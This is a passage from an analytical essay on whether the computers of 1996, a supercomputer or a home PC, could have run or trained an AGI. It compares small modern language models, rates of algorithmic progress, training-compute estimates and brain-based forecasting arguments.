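The model with 15 million weights writes short, simple stories in mostly correct English, which no program of 1996 could do from an arbitrary opening sentence. On the 83 MHz Pentium, a story of 200 tokens takes about 12 minutes. But the model contains almost no knowledge from outside children's stories, and even with one byte per weight it needed 19.8 megabytes of memory, more than a typical home PC of 1996 had. The chat model on the Athlon was less coherent. Its reply to "Open the pod bay doors, HAL", a line from the film *2001*, began with a related phrase and then turned into nonsense about network machines.

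Better programming would make these models faster. At 0.43 tokens per second, Yeo's laptop did about 13 million FLOP/s, a fifteenth of its peak. Yeo described his version as a weekend job, and his compiler handled the model's arithmetic poorly. Each token requires fetching 60 megabytes of four-byte weights, so if the memory delivered 100 megabytes per second, the laptop could have produced 1.7 tokens per second, four times as many.

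Two projects from November 2026 answer questions instead of telling stories. One of them, Tiny 2.1, has 367,000 weights and fits on a floppy disk. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev squeezes an AI language model onto a floppy*, it learned about 3,500 facts, each in many wordings, and needs 540 kilobytes of memory. It answers within a few seconds on a Pentium. In its developer's tests, reported in Centrum.cz's *S pomocí Claude udělal chatbota, který se vejde na disketu*, the model was right about 90% of the time when a question resembled its training data, but only 61% of the time on 780 questions with unfamiliar wording. When journalists tried it for Xataka's *Alguien ha creado un modelo de IA que cabe en un disquete*, long or complicated questions produced nonsense.

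The other project runs on a Super Nintendo, with help from a 21 MHz processor in the game cartridge. The journalist Benj Edwards used a model with 120 billion weights to train one with 2.2 million. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now running on a 35-year-old Nintendo console*, he says the small model is often confidently wrong and "is not a useful assistant". One version can also look up the opening sentences of 150,000 encyclopedia articles, which are stored outside the network.

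### A billion weights in 1996

A language model with a billion weights needs two FLOP per weight, or 2 × 10^9 FLOP, to produce each token. ASCI Red ran at 10^12 FLOP/s, so it could have produced at most 500 tokens per second. It also had plenty of memory, since a billion one-byte weights take up only one gigabyte. Exchanging results between its processors after every layer would have taken a great deal of time, but even at 1% of the maximum speed it would have produced five tokens per second, about as fast as a person reads.

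ASCI Red, completed in 1997, could have held a far more capable model, DeepSeek's R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning to solve problems in mathematics and programming. At four bits each, R1's 671 billion weights take up about 340 of the machine's 600 gigabytes. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights, 37 billion, for each token. ASCI Red's arithmetic speed would have allowed about 14 tokens per second. At 1% of that rate, a 10,000-token solution to a difficult problem would have taken 20 hours.

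Nobody can check these figures, because Sandia retired the machine long ago. They are still good evidence that the best computer of the period could have run a program that does a wide range of intellectual work, frustratingly slowly but fast enough to be useful. Memory mattered as much as speed. Li found that the number of facts a mixture-of-experts model stores depends more on its total number of weights than on how many it uses for each token.

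The home PC is much slower. At its peak of 130 million FLOP/s, it needs 15 seconds of arithmetic per token for the model with a billion weights. The weights don't fit in memory, so it must also read the whole gigabyte from disk for each token, which takes 250 seconds at 4 megabytes per second. A reply of 100 words, or about 130 tokens, would take nine hours. Four-bit weights would halve the amount to read, but the reply would still take at least four and a half hours.

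Some models read only a small part of their weights for each token. TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs* (2026) describes one with 28.9 million weights that runs on a $10 microcontroller, a tiny computer for household devices. The microcontroller has about 8.5 megabytes of working memory. The model's developer moved 25 million of the weights to a table in slower storage, and the model reads about six rows of that table per token. It writes almost ten tokens per second.

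This arrangement would have suited a home PC of 1996, whose disk could have found six rows in about 90 milliseconds. But the stored weights don't make the model much more intelligent. It writes short stories but can't answer questions or follow instructions. The developer attributes these limits to the small size of the part that does the reasoning, which has about four million weights.

### How quickly models are shrinking

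These calculations take the size of the model as fixed, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same test score from fewer weights. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured the trend with 29 openly available models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They trained small reference models of different sizes and used them, together with the scores of existing models, to estimate how the score depends on size. They then calculated each model's density:

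density = weights a reference model would need for the same score ÷ weights the model actually has

A model's density is the size of a reference model that would score equally well, divided by the model's own size. A model with 2 billion weights that scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, so the size needed for a given score halved in that time. MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion weights, matched the 7-billion-weight Mistral model that had come out four months earlier.

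If this continued, even the home PC would eventually benefit. At the 13 million FLOP/s that Yeo's laptop achieved, a model that writes five tokens per second can have at most 1.3 million weights. Shrinking a 7-billion-weight model to that size would take 12 to 13 halvings, or about three and a half years.

But the trend may be slower than this. In Li's example, a 2026 model matches a 2023 model ten times its size, which works out to one halving every 11 months. Halving every 3.3 months would have reduced the size by a factor of nearly 2,000 over the same period. The example doesn't disprove the faster rate, because an even smaller model might also match the one from 2023. At the slower rate, it would take more than 11 years to get a model that the home PC could run.

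Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models. Their largest reference model had only 0.8 billion weights, so they extrapolated to compare it with much larger ones. They also found that two common ways of shrinking an existing model usually lower its density. One is pruning, which removes some weights, and the other is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one.

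Test scores may also overstate the ability of small models. If the training data resemble the test questions, a small model can match a large one on the test and still be worse at most other tasks. Tiny 2.1 is an extreme example, since its score fell from 90% to 61% when the wording changed. The trend also doesn't extend to obscure facts, as Li's questions showed.

Developing all these programs also took computers that nobody had in 1996. Stockfish's developers tested their changes on modern machines, and Karpathy trained his small models on stories written by larger ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, one of the most capable models of 2026, produced the training data for Tiny 2.1. A PC owner in 1996 could have run some of these models if given the finished weights on a disk, but had neither the computers nor the larger models needed to make them.

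## Whether the program could have been found and trained with 1996 computers

Small language models can run on old PCs, but only much faster computers could have produced them. The same might be true of an AGI, and this is the most serious objection to the claim that only the program was missing.

If researchers in 1996 had had an excellent training method but no finished weights, the time they needed to train an AGI would have depended on how much training it takes. Estimates of that amount differ enormously.

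### Two thousand years, or 630,000

The lowest estimate comes from human childhood. If a brain does 10^14 FLOP/s and a person takes 20 years to become a competent adult, growing up takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. ASCI Red, at 10^12 FLOP/s, would have needed 2,000 years to do that much computation, and a home PC would have needed 15 million years.

Language models take far more computing to train. OpenAI has not said how much it used to train GPT-4, its best model of early 2023, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At that figure, ASCI Red would have needed about 630,000 years and the home PC nearly five billion. By most definitions, GPT-4 was not an AGI. Cannell expects in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that training a human-level AGI on graphics processors takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, or between 30,000 and three million years on ASCI Red.

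These figures are for known methods, and methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given level falls to a third every year, it will fall by a factor of 3^12, or about 530,000, in 12 years. By about 2035, training a model as good as GPT-4 on ASCI Red would then take a little over a year instead of 630,000 years. This estimate assumes that the threefold rate is right and will continue. It also assumes, more doubtfully, that the improvements work on a machine as small as ASCI Red.

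### How fast training gets cheaper

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a halving time of nine months for image recognition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the rate between twofold and sixfold a year.

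Some estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that changing the statistical assumptions can move some estimates by almost a factor of ten. The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. For each score on a combined index of ten tests, it measures how quickly the lowest training compute used to reach that score fell. The median across all scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

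Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the method was unreliable because its results varied so much. The table in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* shows a yearly fall of about twofold for one score and about 30,000-fold for the score just below it. But Shah agreed that a threefold rate is too low for this kind of progress.

A catch-up rate describes developers who already know that the goal is reachable and can train a small model on text written by a larger one. The small model's training compute doesn't include the compute used for the larger one. Researchers in 1996 had no larger model to learn from, so a catch-up rate makes their task look easier than it was.

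A more suitable test is Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, because their largest training runs took 10^19 FLOP, which ASCI Red could have done in about four months. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them with fairly easy questions, mostly multiple choice. The compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of only 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Measured separately, better text was worth a factor of 12 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. (The two gains overlap, so they don't multiply to 44.)

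A visitor from the future could bring a training method to 1996, but not the text of the later internet. Patel and Han measured a gain of 1.24 times a year from better training methods alone.

### Improvements that need a large computer

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, explain why small training runs have gained so little. The threefold rate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the known improvements from a small model, both one at a time and all at once. Together, these improvements accounted for less than a factor of ten. Improvements they took from other papers added less than another factor of ten.

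Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute available. Before 2017, the usual language model was an LSTM, a network that processes a text one word at a time and updates a running summary. A transformer can use all the earlier words directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds in a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gave a factor of several hundred.

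In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes explains how this misleads people who measure progress. If everyone had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their computers, the advantage over LSTMs would have kept growing, and the usual method would have counted that as continuing algorithmic progress, although nobody had improved the algorithm. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer and one correction to how developers balance model size against the amount of training text, better learning algorithms have probably saved less than a factor of ten in computing since 2018.

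Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a training run of 10^16 FLOP, algorithms have become only about 20 times more efficient since 2012, which is less than computer hardware improved in the same period. A run of that size is about the right scale for a home PC of 1996, which would have needed more than two years to complete it.

The next table shows how long each rate would have to continue before ASCI Red could train GPT-4's equal in one year.

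| Estimate | Gain per year | Years of progress needed |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, catching up | 16 to 60 times | 3 to 5 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 7 to 19 |
| Ho and colleagues | about 3 times | 12 |
| Patel and Han, recipes and text | 1.57 times | 30 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 FLOP | about 1.3 times | about 50 |
| Patel and Han, recipes only | 1.24 times | 62 |

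The lower rows are the better guide to 1996 because they describe runs that a computer of that year could have completed, but they are still uncertain. Ho and colleagues looked for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves open whether gains grow with scale, because there are too few leading models of very different sizes to compare. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their large-scale figures from models with at most 29 million weights, but they measured the small-scale figures, which matter more here, directly.

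A defender of the 1996 claim could also argue that hardly anyone has tried to make small runs efficient, since the money is in large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a lasting limit on compute, researchers might develop methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much more efficient small runs could become.

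### Why a childhood is so much cheaper

Everything so far assumes that an AGI would learn roughly as language models do. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes compares the computation needed to train a mind with the computation needed to run it for a year. He calculates a ratio of about 20 for a newborn who grows into a competent 20-year-old engineer, because the brain runs at much the same speed throughout. For AI, he cites a ratio of several hundred million from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who apparently extrapolated from language models.

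The gap comes almost entirely from the amount of experience. A typical language model needs about six FLOP per weight for each token in training and two FLOP per weight for each token when it runs. The number of weights cancels out:

training cost ÷ yearly running cost = 3 × (tokens in training ÷ tokens in a year's work)

At five tokens per second, a year of uninterrupted work is about 160 million tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion, which would take 1,900 years to process at that pace, so its ratio is about 5,700. Larger models have higher ratios because they need more text to make good use of their size. A common rule, called Chinchilla scaling after a 2022 DeepMind model, is to train on 20 tokens per weight. By that rule, a network with as many weights as the brain has synapses (10^14) should be trained on almost 13 million years' worth of text at the same pace, giving a ratio of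 about 38 million. A network ten times larger would reach Karnofsky's range.

Some people conclude that human brains are badly undertrained. On this view, a brain of that size would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans died of other causes long before then. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it is most of the explanation. He thinks the brain's real storage capacity is much smaller than the argument requires, and he notes that people's skills tend to level off. He also expects the brain's learning method to differ so much from a transformer's that the rule may not apply to it. He says he has no great explanation of his own.

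The figure of 20 also leaves out the search for a learning method. A newborn inherits its method through genes shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, but researchers have to find that method before they can train a program.

For the computers of 1996, this ratio matters as much as any estimate of the brain's computing power. Suppose Yudkowsky is right that a home PC of the period could run an AGI at human speed. If the ratio is 20, the PC could also train the AGI in 20 years. ASCI Red, about 8,000 times as fast, could train it in less than a day if someone could supply 20 years of experience that quickly. If the ratio is 300 million, the PC would need 300 million years and ASCI Red nearly 40,000.

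So the objection from training succeeds only if an AGI must learn the way language models do, with huge amounts of compute. Byrnes expects that a different kind of AI will eventually get from a random starting point to AGI with very little compute, but he has no working example.

Even if training the program once takes little computing power, developers may have to repeat it. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) predicts that they will have to do something like raising a child many times before they have a good enough starting point. A laboratory with 100 home PCs could have started 100 attempts at once in 1996, but it would have had to wait until 2016 to compare the results.

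### What ASCI Red could have learned from

ASCI Red could do about 3 × 10^19 FLOP in a year. By the Chinchilla rule, the best use of that is to train a language model with about 500 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of text. A home PC running for a year could train one with about six million weights.

With a training run of nearly this size, Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, training it takes three hours on eight H100 chips and costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. Eight H100s can do about 9 × 10^19 FLOP in three hours at the usual precision, which would have taken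 ASCI Red less than three years.

GPT-2 wrote fluent paragraphs but soon became incoherent, so it was a long way from an AGI. Still, no program of the 1990s could write as well. With the methods and text of 2026, the best computer of 1996 could probably have trained a model like it before 2000, if its processors didn't spend too much time exchanging data.

Less text was available in 1996 than in 2026, but there was enough in digital form for a year's training on ASCI Red. The search engine AltaVista indexed about 30 million web pages in 1996. At five kilobytes of text per page, that is 150 gigabytes, or nearly 40 billion tokens, about an eighth of what GPT-3 was trained on. Ten billion tokens take up about 40 gigabytes, which would have fitted easily on ASCI Red's disks but would have filled the disks of 20 to 40 home PCs. Downloading them over a home modem would have taken about four months.

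The quality of the text available in 1996 was a bigger problem than the quantity. GPT-2 learned from pages that users of Reddit, a discussion site founded in 2005, had linked to and voted for. The best collection that Patel and Han tested was selected from scrapes of the whole internet by a trained program that picks out the pages that make models better. Nobody had sorted the web in either way in 1996.

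Pictures were even scarcer. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that persuaded most AI researchers to take neural networks seriously in 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train. ASCI Red could have done that much arithmetic in six days, and the home PC in about 120 years. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that better methods had cut the compute needed for AlexNet's performance by a factor of 44 by 2019, which would reduce the home PC's time to less than three years. But AlexNet learned from more than a million photographs that people had labelled by hand, and no such collection existed in the 1990s. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* quotes four reasons that Geoffrey Hinton, whose group built AlexNet, gave for why neural networks had disappointed people earlier. The first two were that the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small and the computers millions of times too slow.

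An AGI that learned like a child would need much less text. Somebody who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words in 20 years, which would fit on one home PC's disk. A child also watches, touches things and gets answers to questions. Even the small black-and-white video in the earlier example, recorded 16 hours a day for 20 years, would take up about 800 terabytes uncompressed. A robot could learn from its camera without storing the pictures, but then it could not learn faster than a child.

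### Whether progress follows hardware

A simpler reason many people reject the 1996 claim is that AI has generally improved when researchers got faster computers. Moravec made this argument in 1998 with examples from his own and neighbouring fields. When common computers reached 10 million instructions per second in the late 1980s, good programs for reading printed text appeared, using hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 million, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996, a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a computer doing 50 million instructions per second and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for 60 years.

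Moravec also expected that training a program would take much more computing power than running it. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as any computer that would fit in a robot, that would learn from large collections of examples and pass the results on to small machines.

The economist Robin Hanson objected, in comments published with Moravec's essay, that the examples were a biased sample. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they knew those problems needed fast computers. They worked instead on problems where they thought the obstacle was their programs' lack of knowledge, which faster hardware would not obviously fix. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. But he conceded that other obstacles would appear if a few researchers suddenly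 received vast computing power.

Hanson also asked whether it would be better to dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec gave an example in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations get powerful enough machines in year 20. If the same budget paid for only ten researchers, their supercomputers would be powerful enough in year 14. He doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, because many discoveries depend on luck and a small group has few chances to be lucky. The same doubt applies to 1996, because giving ASCI Red to one AI laboratory would have allowed a few large experiments, while finding the right program may have taken thousands.

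Later writers have made the general argument more strongly. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and reward), called it "the bitter lesson" in a 2019 essay. He argued that in chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers who built their own knowledge of the problem into their programs later lost to people who used general methods of search and learning on faster computers.

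In 2022, Cannell used the idea to forecast when AGI would arrive. He ranked animals and neural networks by the total operations each uses for learning, and found that this ranking matched their capabilities well. He then extrapolated the growth of computing power and estimated a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. On his scale, the AI of the mid-1990s should have been about as capable as the worm *C. elegans*, and AI should have matched honey bees between 2012 and 2016.

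Cannell's own numbers show how little of the available hardware AI researchers were using. He estimates that a bee's lifetime of learning takes 10^17 operations, which ASCI Red could have performed in about a day, and that a lizard's takes 10^19, which would have needed less than four months. He puts a human's at 10^25, which would have needed more than 300,000 years.

The weakness of all these arguments is that researchers discover what their computers let them test. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* cites Hanson's suggestion that algorithms and hardware often improve at similar rates because faster hardware lets people try more algorithms. If so, discoveries will follow improvements in hardware even when the discoveries themselves need very little computing power. The last item on Hinton's list is an example. For years, researchers used the wrong formula for the output of each unit in a network.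 The replacement sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others alone, which takes less computation than the old formula. Researchers had avoided it partly because of a theoretical worry, until experiments showed that it worked. A 1996 PC could have used it. Stockfish is a larger example, since it would have matched Kasparov on a PC of about that age.

History is good evidence that slow computers delay discovery, but weak evidence of how fast a computer the finished program needs. Small experiments can also mislead. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that some improvements that help large models do almost nothing for small ones, or make them worse. A researcher with a 1996 workstation who thought of the transformer might reasonably have dropped it, since Karpathy's very small transformer did worse at reading digits than the 1989 design.

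People often ask why there was no AGI if the hardware was good enough. This is Cogliati's argument from experience again, and its strength depends on which computer they mean. For the home PC, it depends on how many owners were looking for an AGI program in the right place, and very few were looking for one at all. For ASCI Red, the argument has almost no force. The machine was used for nuclear weapons work and other physics, so we would expect nobody to have found an AGI on it whether or not it was fast enough.

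### Forecasting from the brain

Most of the estimates above start from the brain, an approach Yudkowsky thinks nobody should use to forecast AI. In a December 2021 essay, he attacked such forecasts, from Moravec's to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra had used several biological quantities, including the computation in one human lifetime and in all of evolution, to estimate the compute needed to train a transformative AI. Yudkowsky repeated the objection he had made to Ngo, that brains and AIs work too differently for such comparisons. He added that the compute researchers need falls as they understand more.

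Karnofsky replied that he used Cotra's report to set bounds rather than to pick a date. He argued that if people can eventually afford enough computing to train an AI by brute force, using methods not much better than today's, AGI will probably arrive by then, and could arrive sooner if somebody has a better idea. This is a fair defence, but it means he can no longer claim that AGI needs that much computing.

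Cannell defends the brain as a standard more directly. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he quotes Yudkowsky's argument that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows, because nerve cells must pump thousands of charged particles in and out for each signal. Cannell replies that closing that gap would leave too little energy per signal for any ordinary computer to work reliably. Either way, the dispute is about energy, and ASCI Red had enough electricity. Even if nerve cells waste energy on each signal, they might send no more signals than the task requires.

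Yudkowsky's criticism removes an objection to the 1996 claim but offers no evidence for it. If he is right, the 2,000 years that ASCI Red would need for a human upbringing don't prove that it was too slow. But they also can't be a starting point for hopeful estimates, such as Byrnes's ratio of 20, which also comes from the brain. Cannell can point out that the most capable systems have come from very large training runs, and that GPT-4's is within the range he gives for human-level AGI. Yudkowsky can answer that people who don't understand intelligence were likely to reach it by brute force first, however much computation a better method might have needed.
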